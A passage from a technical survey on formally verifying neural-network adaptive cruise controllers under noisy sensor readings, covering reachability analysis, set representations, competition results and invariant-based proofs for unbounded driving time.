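- **Maximum norm.** Both errors may reach their limits at once, and the command changes by up to 0.7 m/s².
- **Euclidean norm.** The squares of the scaled errors add up to at most 1, so the limit is √(0.2² + 0.5²), or about 0.54 m/s².
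- **Sum norm.** The scaled errors themselves add up to at most 1, so the worst case puts everything into the velocity reading and the limit is 0.5 m/s².

The smaller bounds cover fewer combinations of errors. A proof for the Euclidean norm doesn't cover a gap reading that is 1 m wrong while the velocity reading is 0.5 m/s wrong. Covering that case would require a radius of √2, which would raise the bound to 0.76 m/s². The maximum norm is the right choice unless there is evidence that the two errors never peak together.

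### Keeping the reading tied to the true state

So far we have assumed a single true state. Verification tools usually handle a set of true states at once, and the command interval then reflects both differences between the states and errors in observing them.

Suppose the gap is between 38 and 42 m and the relative velocity is between −6 and −4 m/s. With observation errors of up to 1 m and 0.5 m/s, the linear controller's braking commands range from 0.9 to 5.1 m/s². But when the gap is 38 m and the relative velocity is −6 m/s, the command is at least 3.7 m/s². The 0.9 m/s² command occurs when the gap is 42 m and the relative velocity is −4 m/s. A tool that treats the reading as independent of the true state combines the fastest approach with the weakest braking, which no permitted error can cause.

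After one period, the actual relative velocity lies between −5.71 and −3.69 m/s, a range of 2.02 m/s. The independent treatment gives −5.91 to −3.49 m/s, a range of 2.42 m/s. The difference grows because the tool no longer accounts for the controller braking harder when the approach is faster. This feedback multiplies an existing spread in velocity by 0.9 in every period. Without it, the multiplier is 1.1, which alone enlarges the spread 117-fold over 50 periods.

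One remedy is to compute a command interval for each true state separately. Lin and colleagues do this for a rover with a neural controller, which takes many verifier queries. They note that the safety analysis becomes more pessimistic as the bounds on the command loosen, and suggest devoting more computation to the network or using shapes tighter than boxes. Tighter shapes don't help in cruise control, because there is only one command and its exact range is already an interval.

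Another remedy is to keep the true state and the reading error as separate variables and carry both through the calculation. The linear formulas from CROWN allow this, since they still contain the readings. Star sets also allow it, since Tran and colleagues describe the state and the command with the same underlying variables, which preserves the relationship between them. Joint analysis of the network and the cars' motion extends this over many periods. *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (2025) instead gives each physical quantity a lower and an upper bound to cover observation errors and the decisions of other drivers. These separate bounds are simple to compute with, but on their own they don't record which values occur together.

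The same loss appears when bounding how much noise can change the command anywhere in a region. In the example, the commands range from 1.6 to 4.4 m/s² without noise and from 0.9 to 5.1 m/s² with it. Comparing the two ranges suggests a change of up to 3.5 m/s², five times the true 0.7. A tighter bound comes from using two copies of the network, one on the true state and one on the reading, and bounding the difference between their outputs. VNN-LIB, the standard language for network verification queries, has been able to express this only since version 2.0. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Daggitt, 2026) defines that version's formal syntax and semantics.

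### Network verifiers in 2025 and 2026

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report on eight teams and 25 benchmarks. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won it, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second. Both tools combine linear relaxation with branch-and-bound on graphics processors. α,β-CROWN has been available in MATLAB since release R2026a, and MathWorks demonstrates it there in *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*.

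The 2026 competition included a cruise control benchmark with one network and 50 problems. α,β-CROWN settled all 50, Vibecheck and PyRAT each settled 49, and the two tools from Vanderbilt University settled 39 and 19. Ladner and colleagues had not yet received a description of the benchmark's properties when they published, so the scores are good evidence that current tools can handle a cruise control network, but not that any of them proved tolerance to noisy readings.

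α,β-CROWN proved 34 of the properties, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each refuted 17. Together that makes 51, more than the number of properties, so the tools must have disagreed on at least one. None of them was penalized, probably because of the rule for near misses. Under this rule, a counterexample whose output misses the required value by no more than 0.0001 earns full points but doesn't overrule another tool's proof. An error of 0.0001 m/s² in a braking command is physically irrelevant, but a proof that holds only by such a margin depends on how the computer rounds, so a safety requirement on the command should leave a larger margin.

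Verification tools can also give wrong answers. In the main track, NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one. Ladner and colleagues name machine-checkable proofs for positive verdicts as a long-term goal.

Several tools can now compute a tight command interval for a controller with a hundred neurons and two or three noisy readings. Networks that process images are harder to analyze. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of 60 problems on a set of image classifiers chosen for their difficulty. A benchmark closer to driving combines a network that generates camera images of a vehicle at a given distance with one that estimates the distance from the image. The best tools settled 20 of its 21 problems, but in 12 of those the estimate could leave the permitted range.

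## How is a collision ruled out over a fixed time?

The usual way to prove safety over a fixed time is forward reachability analysis. It starts from the set of allowed starting states, computes every state the cars could be in one control period later, and repeats this until the time is up. A 5-second proof with a control period of 0.1 seconds takes 50 steps.

### One control period

Let Xₜ be a set that contains every state the closed loop can be in at the start of period t, so that X₀ is the set of starting states. Each round has four steps:

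1. **Add the noise.** Widen Xₜ by the noise radius of each measured quantity. The result contains every reading the network can receive.
2. **Bound the commands.** Compute a command interval for these readings, using any sound method for bounding a network's output.
3. **Move the cars.** Apply the equations of motion to every state in Xₜ and every command in the interval. A continuous-time tool produces two sets here, one for the whole period and one, Xₜ₊₁, for its end.
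4. **Check.** If the set for the whole period does not touch the unsafe set, start the next round from Xₜ₊₁.

If all 50 checks pass, the system is verified. If one fails, the tool has to tighten its bounds or find a real run that enters the unsafe set.

Step 3 moves the set of true states, not the widened set, because moving the widened set would treat observation noise as a disturbance of the motion. If the readings are exact, step 1 is unnecessary, and *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems* (Xiang and Shao, 2023) gives the remaining loop as an algorithm. It uses one tool to bound the network's output and another, CORA, to compute the cars' motion.

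### Why the sets grow

The steps are simple, but small losses in each round can ruin the result. The linear controller a = 0.2(30 − p) − v is a good test case because its true reachable set can be worked out exactly. Suppose again that the gap starts between 38 and 42 m and the relative velocity between −6 and −4 m/s, with reading errors of up to 1 m and 0.5 m/s. Let q = p − 30 be the distance from the target gap. In the two-state model, one control period gives

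q(t+1) = 0.999 q(t) + 0.095 v(t) − 0.005 w(t)

v(t+1) = −0.02 q(t) + 0.9 v(t) − 0.1 w(t),

where w(t) is the command error caused by the noise, at most 0.7 m/s² in either direction. Three ways of computing the reachable set after 50 periods give very different answers:

| What the computation keeps | Gap after 5 s | Relative velocity after 5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Separate ranges for state and command | −365 to 428 m | −444 to 443 m/s |
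| Exact motion within a period, a box between periods | 22.6 to 40.4 m | −2.6 to 1.7 m/s |
| All links to the starting state and the errors | 28.1 to 34.9 m | −1.5 to 0.6 m/s |

The first computation loses the link between state and command in every period. After 2.8 seconds its set includes collisions, so a tool using this method would return "unknown" for a safe system.

The second computation handles each period correctly but then encloses the result in a box, which keeps only a range for each variable. The widths of the ranges add up whatever the sign of the coefficient, so −0.02 widens the box as much as +0.02 would. This loses the controller's correction for a gap that is too long or too short, which the minus sign represents. As a result, the box grows by about 1.5% per period, even though the difference between two runs eventually shrinks by 2.7% per period. This growth, caused by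 repeatedly enclosing a set in a shape that doesn't fit it, is called the wrapping effect.

The third row gives the true range. The gap stays above 28 m throughout, so this is a complete proof of safety over the fixed time for noise of up to 1 m and 0.5 m/s, though the controller is a one-line formula, not a neural network.

The third row also shows how much each source of uncertainty contributes. The starting gap was uncertain by 2 m in either direction, but after 5 seconds this accounts for only 1.2 m, because the controller steers every run towards the same gap. The noise accounts for another 2.2 m, and its share is still growing. A proof that allows uncertain starting states but assumes exact readings therefore covers only the uncertainty that the controller itself reduces.

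More control periods mean more opportunities for such losses. Sasaki and colleagues suspect this is why most tools fail on the competition's cart-pole benchmark. Its controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, which gives 500 control periods, ten times as many as in the cruise control benchmark.

### Shapes that lose less

A box can't represent that one variable is large whenever another is small. Verification tools use several richer shapes, most of which start by describing each state with a few shared unknowns.

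**Zonotopes.** A zonotope contains all points

x = c + β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + … + βₖgₖ,

where c is the centre, the g's are fixed vectors called generators, and each β is any number from −1 to 1. Linear motion just multiplies the centre and the generators by a matrix, so the zonotope follows it without loss. In the example, 2 generators for the starting state and 100 for the reading errors (two in each of 50 periods) reproduce the third row exactly. Since noise adds generators in every period, a tool eventually has to merge some of them into a box to save time, which brings back some of the wrapping effect.

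**Star sets.** A star set uses the same formula but allows any list of linear inequalities as constraints on the β's. This makes it easy to split the set in two at an unstable neuron and treat each half exactly. Tran and colleagues use this to compute exact reachable sets for networks with linear car models, but the number of pieces grows quickly over time. Their faster, approximate method encloses all the pieces in one box at every time step. This keeps a single set but introduces the losses in the second row of the table.

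**Polynomial zonotopes** also allow products and powers of the β's, so the set can be curved. CORA uses this shape for both the network and the cars.

A **Taylor model** is a polynomial in the starting values plus a remainder interval that contains the polynomial's error. JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach both use Taylor models for the cars' motion. For the network, JuliaReach uses zonotopes and CROWN-Reach uses linear bounds from CROWN.

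The air drag in the six-state benchmark shows how the shapes differ. If the ego velocity is between 30 and 30.2 m/s, it equals 30.1 + 0.1β, and its square is

906.01 + 6.02β + 0.01β².

A polynomial zonotope can keep all three terms. A zonotope replaces the last term with 0.005 ± 0.005, using a new unknown unrelated to β. A Taylor model cut off after the linear term puts that term in the remainder as an interval from 0 to 0.01. Since the drag coefficient is 0.0001, the choice of representation changes the result by about a millionth. The cars in the benchmark move almost linearly, and JuliaReach verifies the benchmark with polynomials that are linear in the state. Curved shapes matter more for vehicles that steer, because turning rotates the reachable set.

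### Splitting the set and keeping the links

If a set is too large for good bounds, a tool can split it and verify each piece separately. For a quadrotor benchmark, CROWN-Reach divides the starting set into 1,024 pieces and takes almost an hour. Without splitting, JuliaReach returns "unknown" on the same benchmark.

Splitting the starting set is less effective against noise, because the full noise box enters again in every period, however small the pieces are. In the example, the box method gives the gap to within 8.9 m in either direction. Splitting the starting states ever more finely would reduce this to 4.8 m at best, while the true value is 3.4 m. Splitting the 100 errors as well would produce far too many cases.

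Keeping the links between periods works better. *Closing the Loop*, by Akinwande and colleagues, introduces CLIPPER, an algorithm that can run in two modes. In the "concrete" mode, it computes a box after each step and starts the next step from that box. In the "symbolic" mode, it joins the copies of the controller and the car model for all time steps into one large computation, then bounds the final state with linear functions of the starting state and the disturbance at every step. CLIPPER still runs the concrete mode first for this mode, because linear bounds on a neuron or a nonlinear term require a range for its inputs.

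CLIPPER can split the set of states at later steps as well as at the start. On the unicycle and a satellite-like attitude control problem, with the same budget of 96 pieces, this made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller in volume than splitting only at the start. The controllers in these benchmarks are small, and most of the looseness comes from the vehicle's motion. CLIPPER can also split on individual neurons, but its selection rule never led it to do so.

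For observation noise, each period must have its own error variables. A computation that used the same variables in all 50 periods would cover only errors that stay constant for the whole drive. In the linear example, it would give the correct range for the gap but put the relative velocity within 0.65 m/s of its central value, when the true figure is 1.04 m/s. JuliaReach simplifies the unicycle benchmark in a similar way by modeling the disturbance as a constant of unknown size, so its result does not cover a disturbance that changes direction.

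### Cruise control in 2020

Tran and colleagues tested an early version of this approach on cruise control. In their scenario, the ego vehicle travels at 30 to 30.5 m/s, 59 to 62 m behind the lead vehicle, which suddenly brakes with a command of −5 m/s². They divided the lead's starting speeds into ranges 1 m/s wide and checked whether, for 5 seconds, the ego vehicle kept the distance required by the ARCH-COMP benchmark.

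The network passed only with the linear car model, where it kept the required distance in all three ranges of the lead car's starting speed above 27 m/s and violated it in all three below. Each proof took just under 10 seconds, while each analysis of the nonlinear model took between 4.5 and 6.5 minutes.

Unlike the current ARCH-COMP benchmark, this scenario requires the network to brake. If the lead car started at 27 m/s and the ego vehicle held its speed, the cars would collide within the 5 seconds. In the linear model, the network brakes well enough at the higher starting speeds.

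The failures with the nonlinear model surprised Tran and colleagues. They attribute them to the added friction term, since they had trained the network on the linear model. But a term this small changes each car's position by less than half a metre in 5 seconds. If friction is the cause, the controller had almost no margin even where it passed. The linear model also advances in steps of 0.1 seconds while the nonlinear one is continuous, so friction isn't the only difference between the two tests. Neither test includes observation noise.

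### Replacing the network by a smaller one

Much of the computing time in each round can go into bounding the network, so Xiang and Shao replace a cruise controller of five layers with 20 neurons each with a smaller one of two layers with five neurons each. They feed both networks the same input and bound the difference between their output commands, which is at most 1.0234, presumably in m/s². The reachability analysis then uses the small network, with its command interval widened to cover this difference.

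The test covers 3 seconds, or 300 rounds with a control period of 0.01 seconds. Analysis time fell from 12.355 seconds to 1.099 seconds.

The published method has an error. Xiang and Shao widen the small network's command interval on each side by half of the maximum difference between the two networks' commands, or about 0.51 m/s². But if the two commands can differ by 1.0234 m/s², the original network's command can lie that far outside the small network's interval. The proof is sound only if the interval is widened by the full difference on each side.

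The correction probably wouldn't change the result, because the test is easy. Both cars start at about 30 m/s with a gap of at least 83 m, and the lead brakes at 2 m/s². If the ego vehicle held its speed, the gap after 3 seconds would still exceed the required distance by more than 20 m. A command error of 0.51 m/s² over that time would reduce that margin by roughly 4.5 m, counting both the shorter gap and the longer distance required at the higher speed.

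The method is also relevant to observation noise, although Xiang and Shao assume exact readings. A smaller network and a wrong reading both widen the command interval, so one could add the two increases and verify the small network with the sum.

### The current benchmark results

The *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) and a report by Sasaki and colleagues a year later give results for the same cruise control benchmark on the same hardware. All four tools that took part in both years verified the benchmark each time. Akinwande and colleagues also used it in 2026 to compare CLIPPER with other tools, but they replaced continuous motion with Euler steps of 0.1 seconds.

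| Tool | ARCH-COMP 2025 | ARCH-COMP 2026 | Euler steps, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 3.091 s | 3.176 s | 60.4 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 2.525 s | 2.920 s | inconclusive |
| JuliaReach | 0.638 s | 0.492 s | not tested |
| immrax | 0.066 s | 0.120 s | 10.0 s |
| OvertPoly | – | – | 12.0 s |
| OVERTVerify | – | – | 111.0 s |
| CLIPPER | – | – | 0.5 s |

Immrax has the shortest times in the competition, but its results are for a network that updates its command continuously. This changed the outcome on two other benchmarks. On one of them, a single pendulum, immrax found a violation where the other tools proved that the controller works.

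The times in the last column come from a different computer, so they aren't comparable with those in the other two. CROWN-Reach has no mode for discrete time, so Akinwande and colleagues changed its source code. It verifies the original benchmark in 3 seconds, so its "inconclusive" result here may reflect the adaptation more than the method. CORA crashed with the settings its developers use for this benchmark, so it ran with a lower limit on the number of generators.

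Unlike the other tools, OvertPoly (Akinwande and colleagues, *Polyhedral Enclosures*) and the older OVERTVerify enclose each nonlinear term of the motion between surfaces made of flat pieces. They encode these pieces and the network's neurons together as a mixed-integer program, which is precise but slow for larger problems. CLIPPER starts from the same enclosures but replaces the pieces with a single pair of linear bounds, which it can process like a network layer. It returns to smaller pieces only where the bounds are too loose. On cruise control, this made it 24 times faster than OvertPoly.

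CLIPPER produced results for 10 of the 12 problems in the comparison, and CORA for 8. But CORA's final sets were often smaller, because CLIPPER reports its sets as boxes.

These are good results on a standard closed-loop verification test, but none of them covers noisy readings, because only the starting states are uncertain. The definition Akinwande and colleagues use allows a disturbance to the motion at every step, but they set it to zero for cruise control.

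### What a noisy version would look like

To add observation noise to the benchmark, one would give the network these five inputs in period t:

set speed, time gap, ego velocity + δ₁(t), gap + δ₂(t), relative velocity + δ₃(t).

The three errors take new values in each period, so a 5-second proof has 150 error variables in addition to the four uncertain starting values. In CLIPPER's joint computation, the errors would enter just before each copy of the network, whereas the existing disturbance enters after it. Linear bounds can handle either position, so the change is small in principle. However, the bounds might not stay tight enough, depending on the noise radius.

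Akinwande and colleagues analyse one driving problem in which the controller's input is uncertain in every period. An automatic emergency braking system, designed by Cai, Fan and Bak (2025), must stop a car before it hits a stationary obstacle. The state consists of the distance to the obstacle, up to 60 m, and the velocity, up to 30 m/s. The controller receives an image, and for the proof a second neural network generates this image from the distance and four other numbers. Each of these four numbers can take a new value between −0.01 and 0.01 in every 0.05-second period. They represent variation in the image that is unrelated to the distance, so they act as observation noise. Their limit of 0.01 does not convert directly into metres.

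Cai, Fan and Bak divided the possible states into 10,000 cells. Simulations found failures in 3,463 cells, and proofs covered 2,669, which left 3,868 undecided. Akinwande and colleagues settled 1,116 of these. For 1,105 of them, they didn't need to analyse the network, because the model includes drag, which slows the car in every step and would stop it in time even if the controller never braked. Reachability analysis of the network settled only 11 cells that this argument didn't cover.

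After 120 hours on a powerful graphics processor, 2,752 cells were still undecided, more than a quarter of the total. The network in this problem is a large image-processing network, so a cruise controller with a hundred neurons and three noisy readings should be much easier to verify. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a tool that verifies the noise-free benchmark in half a second can also handle noise.

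### Working backwards from the collision

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability works backward from the unsafe set to find the states from which some sequence of errors can lead there within the time limit. Lin and colleagues adapted it to controllers with observation errors in a method called RoVer-CoRe.

The method needs a function l(x) that is positive in safe states and zero or negative in unsafe ones. If a collision means p ≤ 0, l(x) can be the gap p. V(x, t) is the smallest value l can reach under any permitted errors between time t and the end, starting from state x. If V(x, 0) is positive, no permitted errors can cause a collision from x in that time.

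Standard versions of this method let the controller choose the best command for the true state. Lin and colleagues instead insert the fixed controller into the equations of motion:

x′ = f(x, π(x + e)).

The controller is now part of the system, and the observation error e is the only input left. (They also allow disturbances of the motion, omitted here.) At the end of the time limit, V equals l. From there, a solver works backwards in small time steps. At each state it needs the error that makes V fall fastest, which means minimising

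∇V · f(x, π(x + e))

over all permitted e. The symbol ∇V stands for the rates at which V changes with each state variable.

For a simple controller, the solver can find this minimum exactly. For a neural network, Lin and colleagues use α,β-CROWN to compute the range of commands for each state and take the minimum over that range. In cruise control, the expression would be

(rate of change of V with p) · v + (rate of change of V with v) · a.

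Where a higher relative velocity is safer, the minimum is at the lower end of the command interval. The solver handles each state separately, so it keeps the link between state and command.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on two other vehicles. The first is an aircraft that must stay within 10 m of a runway's centreline for 20 seconds while a network estimates its position from camera images. A short formula controls the aircraft using these estimates. From the chosen starting state, they proved safety for error bounds wide enough to contain 99.68% of the errors observed in a test set.

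The second is a rover with a neural controller, used to compare RoVer-CoRe with NNV 2.0, a later version of Tran and colleagues' tool. The rover drives at 1 m/s towards a goal with a round obstacle in the way, and its readings can be wrong by up to 0.5 m in each direction and 0.1 radians in heading. Both tools computed the set of states from which the rover might hit the obstacle. NNV's set was 1.86 times larger for a time limit of half a second and 3.17 times larger for 2.5 seconds. Both methods overestimate the danger, so the smaller set is better. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, and RoVer-CoRe took about 27 seconds on a graphics processor.

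The difference grows with the time limit, as expected from the wrapping effect, because NNV encloses its result in a box at every step. When Lin and colleagues tried a more precise setting without these boxes, NNV's set was still 2.04 times larger at 1 second, and beyond that the number of pieces became unmanageable. The developers of one of the two methods ran the comparison, and it covers only one rover and one obstacle, so the ratios may not apply to cars.

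They also compared RoVer-CoRe with random simulation, this time for a rover controller stored as a table. For every state on a grid, they ran 10,000 simulations with random errors and recorded the worst outcome. The simulations missed many of the unsafe states that RoVer-CoRe had found, even though the estimates stopped changing after about a tenth of the runs, which would normally suggest that they were reliable. For several of the missed states, RoVer-CoRe could produce the errors that led to collisions. Random simulation missed these states because random errors mostly cancel out over time instead of pushing in the same direction for many steps, as the dangerous sequences do.

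RoVer-CoRe's solver computes V only at grid points and approximates it in between, so a result close to zero needs an extra margin for numerical error, whereas CORA's sets are designed to include such errors. The formula also assumes, as immrax did in the competition, that the controller reacts continuously, so it would have to be modified for a network that holds its command for 0.1 seconds.

RoVer-CoRe is limited most by the number of state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, the two-state cruise control model needs 10,000 points, fewer than the million in the rover comparison. The six-state benchmark would need 10¹² points, or 10¹⁰ if the gap replaced the two positions. For noisy readings, RoVer-CoRe therefore suits the two-state model well, but the six-state benchmark, which includes delayed braking, still needs methods that propagate sets of states forward in time.

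## How can a collision be ruled out for a drive of any length?

A proof that covers 5 seconds of driving does not rule out a collision after that. In the ARCH-COMP benchmark, an ego vehicle that holds its speed passes the 5-second test but gets too close to the car ahead soon afterwards. A longer analysis still covers only a limited time, and the computed sets of reachable states often grow as it runs.

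A proof that covers 5 seconds extends to a drive of any length if every state the cars can be in after 5 seconds is also an allowed starting state, because the same proof then covers each following 5 seconds. The benchmark doesn't meet this condition, because the lead vehicle starts at 32 m/s or more and has slowed to about 23 m/s by the end of the 5 seconds.

An invariant makes the chaining work, using a single control period instead of 50. It is a set of states with these properties:

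- It contains every starting state.
- It contains no unsafe state.
- If the state is in the set when a control period starts, it is still in the set when the period ends, for every permitted reading error and lead behaviour, and the cars don't collide in between.

The state then can't leave the set in the first period, so it can't leave in the second either, and so on. The length of the drive plays no role. (A barrier certificate describes such a set by the sign of a function.)

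### An invariant found by hand

For the linear controller a = 0.2(30 − p) − v, two equations are enough to find an invariant. Take the same starting states as before, with gaps of 38 to 42 m and relative velocities of −6 to −4 m/s, and the same reading errors of up to 1 m and 0.5 m/s. Let q = p − 30 again be the distance from the target gap, and define

y₁ = q + 1.30v and y₂ = q + 3.65v.

The factors 1.30 and 3.65 are chosen so that the next value of each combination depends only on its current value and the noise. In one period, y₁ shrinks by 2.7% and the noise can change it by at most 0.095. For y₂, the figures are 7.4% and 0.26.

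No run can leave the set of states in which y₁ lies between −7 and 7 and y₂ between −14 and 14, because at the edge of this set y₁ shrinks by 0.19 per period and y₂ by 1.04, which is more than the noise can add. The set contains all the starting states, and the smallest gap in it is 11.3 m. The commands in it stay below 6 m/s², so the gap can dip by less than 1 cm between samples. This proves that the cars never collide, however long the drive.

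The bound of 11.3 m is loose. The noise can push the gap at most 3.5 m below its target in the long run, so the true gap never falls below 26.5 m. But an invariant set can prove safety without being tight, as long as it contains no collisions and any state that starts in it stays in it. For a neural network, the difficulty is finding a set that meets both conditions.

### The braking condition with noisy readings

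One way to rule out a collision for a drive of any length is to prove that the car never leaves the set of states from which full braking still prevents a collision, 2Bp ≥ v². Under full braking, v² − 2Bp stays constant because its rate of change is 2vB − 2Bv = 0. A car in this set can therefore always stay in it by braking fully.

With noisy readings, the controller doesn't know p and v. Let p and v stand for the readings for the moment. The true gap is then at least p − ε_p, and the true approach speed is at most |v| + ε_v, where ε_p and ε_v are the two noise radii. If even this combination satisfies the braking condition, so does the true state:

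2B(p − ε_p) ≥ (|v| + ε_v)².

With a braking limit of 6 m/s² and an approach speed of 10 m/s, a car with exact readings needs a gap of at least 100/12 = 8.33 m. If the gap reading can be off by up to 1 m and the velocity reading by up to 0.5 m/s, the gap reading must be at least 10.5²/12 + 1 = 10.19 m. The gap error accounts for 1 m of the increase and the velocity error for the remaining 0.85 m. The velocity part grows with speed, because each additional metre per second adds more braking distance at higher speeds.

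This condition assumes that the car can brake immediately. If the controller instead commands zero relative acceleration and can't correct this for 0.1 seconds, the required gap also includes the distance the cars close in that time.

| Approach speed read | Exact readings | With noise | With noise and 0.1 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 8.33 m | 10.19 m | 11.24 m |
| 20 m/s | 33.33 m | 36.02 m | 38.07 m |
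| 30 m/s | 75.00 m | 78.52 m | 81.57 m |

These are measured gaps, and the true gap may differ. Suppose a controller brakes fully, with no delay, as soon as its readings fail the noisy condition, and the true approach speed is 10 m/s. If both errors make the situation look safer than it is, the controller starts braking at a true gap of 8.33 m, the smallest gap at which it can still avoid a collision. If both errors point the other way, it starts at 12.08 m, almost 4 m earlier than necessary.

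### Proving a set of safe commands

Teuber and colleagues split the proof into a part about the cars and a part about the network. Their method, VerSAILLE, starts from a control envelope, which is a rule that lists the safe commands in each state without choosing among them. For cruise control, the envelope always allows full braking. It allows zero relative acceleration if

2B(p + Tv) > v²,

so that full braking will still be enough after one more period at constant speed. It allows any other command that passes the end-of-period test described earlier.

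The proof that this envelope is safe uses differential dynamic logic, a formal language for programs whose steps alternate with continuous motion. The model is a loop in which the controller picks any allowed command and the cars then move for at most T seconds. Teuber and colleagues use KeYmaera X, a program that checks such proofs, to show that one pass through the loop preserves the braking condition. Since the loop may repeat any number of times, the result covers drives of any length. The proof is needed only once because the envelope doesn't depend on any particular network.

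The remaining step is to check that the network never gives a command outside the envelope in any state that satisfies the braking condition. If it never does, the safety proof covers the network, because the proof holds for any choice of commands within the envelope. This check considers single commands and doesn't require following the cars through time, so it avoids the accumulating loss of precision that makes long reachability proofs difficult.

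### Checking a curved condition

The braking condition contains v², and most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues' second method, Mosaic, bridges this gap in four steps:

1. **Replace curves by straight pieces.** At a braking limit of 100 m/s², the needed gap is v²/200. For approach speeds up to 100 m/s, one could require 12.5 m below 50 m/s and 50 m above it. A state that meets this stricter requirement also meets the original one.
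2. **Divide the states into tiles.** On each tile, the same linear conditions apply throughout. Cruise control needs 20 tiles, each with up to ten combinations of conditions on the command.
3. **Run a network verifier on each tile.** The verifier, nnenum, returns every region in which the network might break the envelope. Within one region, the network reduces to a single linear formula.
4. **Check each region exactly.** An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of formulas has a solution, tests the region against the original quadratic condition and discards false alarms.

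The last step makes the method complete for networks built from ReLU neurons, which means that, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a real violation. The step works because the solver handles only the few inputs of a linear formula, not the whole network. When Teuber and colleagues gave whole networks to six general-purpose solvers, none settled the question, and several were still running after 12 hours.

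With the coarsest curve approximation, the method took 47 seconds on a cruise control network with two layers of 64 neurons and 87 seconds on one with four layers. Finer approximations sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, with times of up to 300 seconds.

The larger network was unsafe. It gave a forbidden command for about 3% of its inputs, and some of these commands led to crashes in simulation. In one crash, the network gave a forbidden command at a gap of around 5 m and an approach speed of around 25 m/s, where full braking would have needed only 3.1 m. Mosaic maps all the regions where the network gives forbidden commands, not just one example, so Teuber and colleagues could retrain the network with about 13% of its practice runs starting in those regions. After two rounds, violations remained only at gaps below 8 cm and relative velocities between −2 and 0.1 m/s. Checking the retrained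 network took 124 seconds.

That small remaining region matters for a proof about drives of any length, because a long drive might enter it. Teuber and colleagues suggest an emergency brake that takes over there, and the proof then covers the network and the brake together. Noisy readings wouldn't show exactly when the car was in the region, so if the gap reading can be wrong by 1 m, the brake would have to engage at readings of up to 1.08 m.

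The guarantee is also limited to gaps of up to 100 m, and the formal model drops any run that goes beyond this range. The guarantee therefore does not cover a network that lets the lead vehicle get 150 m ahead and then catches up too fast. Covering this case would require extending the range or proving that the car always re-enters it at a safe speed.

Teuber and colleagues also tried four closed-loop tools on 0.009% of the states they had verified. One of them, NNV, took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds of driving, and the others returned "unknown". These tools came from the 2022 competition and weren't built for this task. In a second experiment, Teuber and colleagues used NNV to check whether any run leaves the braking invariant, but NNV can't represent the curved boundary, so they had to leave out states close to it. With one choice of settings, even the original, unsafe network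 passed the test, because the omitted states were the ones in which networks most often fail.

### Adding noise to the logical proof

The published cruise control proof assumes exact readings. To include noise, one would keep the envelope and its proof and change only the check on the network. One would check whether, in any true state that satisfies the braking condition, a permitted reading error can make the network give a command outside the envelope for that true state.

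Teuber and colleagues' main theorem already allows for observation errors, because it holds for any description of a controller that relates states to possible commands, even if a state has several. For the computation, a fixed first layer can add the errors to the true gap and relative velocity. This keeps the reading tied to the true state, but the query then has four inputs instead of two. The exact check in step 4 therefore needs more computation, since the worst-case amount rises very steeply with the number of inputs.

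A harder requirement is that the network must command full braking whenever its readings could come from a state on the boundary of the braking condition, where only full braking keeps the car safe. With exact readings, this applies to one gap at each approach speed, such as 8.33 m at 10 m/s with a braking limit of 6 m/s². With errors of up to 1 m in the gap and 0.5 m/s in the speed, it applies to every gap reading from 6.52 m to 10.19 m at the same speed reading. A trained network is unlikely to output exactly 6 m/s² across this whole range unless something clips its output.

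A smaller invariant relaxes this requirement. If the proof uses 5 m/s² in the braking condition while the brakes can deliver 6, any command between 5 and 6 m/s² is enough at the boundary as long as the gap is still closing at a noticeable speed. The required gap is then longer, 12.03 m instead of 10.19 m for a reading of 10 m/s.

*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt et al., 2026) gives a logical proof for a different vehicle, a car in wind that steers by a noisy reading of its position. The network receives the current and previous readings and changes the car's velocity. A proof by induction in the theorem prover Agda covers unlimited time, provided that the network satisfies one condition on its readings and output, which a network verifier checks separately. VerSAILLE divides the work in the same way. Cruise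 control would be harder to treat with this approach, because its language, Vehicle, accepted only linear conditions on the network when Teuber and colleagues compared it with their own method, according to their report.

### A grid with one command per cell

Another approach, from *Learning on Abstract Domains* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), avoids analysing the network almost entirely. It divides the state space into small boxes and trains the network to take the lower and upper limits of a box as input instead of the exact state. The network therefore gives the same command everywhere in a box, so running it once per box produces a finite table of its commands.

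The program starts with a list of the cells that contain the starting states. For each cell on the list, it looks up the command, computes a box around all possible next states, and adds every cell that the box touches. When no new cell appears, the explored cells form an invariant, which means the system can never leave them. If none of them contains a collision, the system is safe for a drive of any length. The size of the network hardly matters, since the program only has to run the network.

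The method may not finish if there are too many cells. Jin and colleagues tested it on a platoon of four cars, which should follow each other closely without colliding. The platoon's state has seven variables, with cells 0.01 or 0.001 wide in each. The program reached its limit after 10 million cells and six hours, without finding a collision. The results table marks the property as verified but also shows that the exploration was incomplete. Unexplored cells could still lead to a crash, so the run doesn't prove safety for unlimited time. It does rule out collisions over some initial period, because the program explores cells in order of how many steps it takes to reach them, but the table doesn't give the length of that period.

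One car following another is a much smaller problem. With cells 0.1 m and 0.1 m/s wide, gaps of up to 100 m and relative velocities between −40 and 40 m/s need 800,000 cells, well under the limit. But the grid introduces errors, because the analysis doesn't track where in a cell the state is. In a cell with relative velocities between −0.1 and 0 m/s, unless the controller brakes at 1 m/s² or more, the gap is still shrinking for some states after one period, and the analysis then treats the state as if it could be anywhere in the cell again. In the analysis, the gap can therefore keep shrinking until the controller brakes that hard. The linear controller above does so only at a gap of about 25 m, although with exact readings it would settle at 30 m. Halving the width of the velocity cells halves this error.

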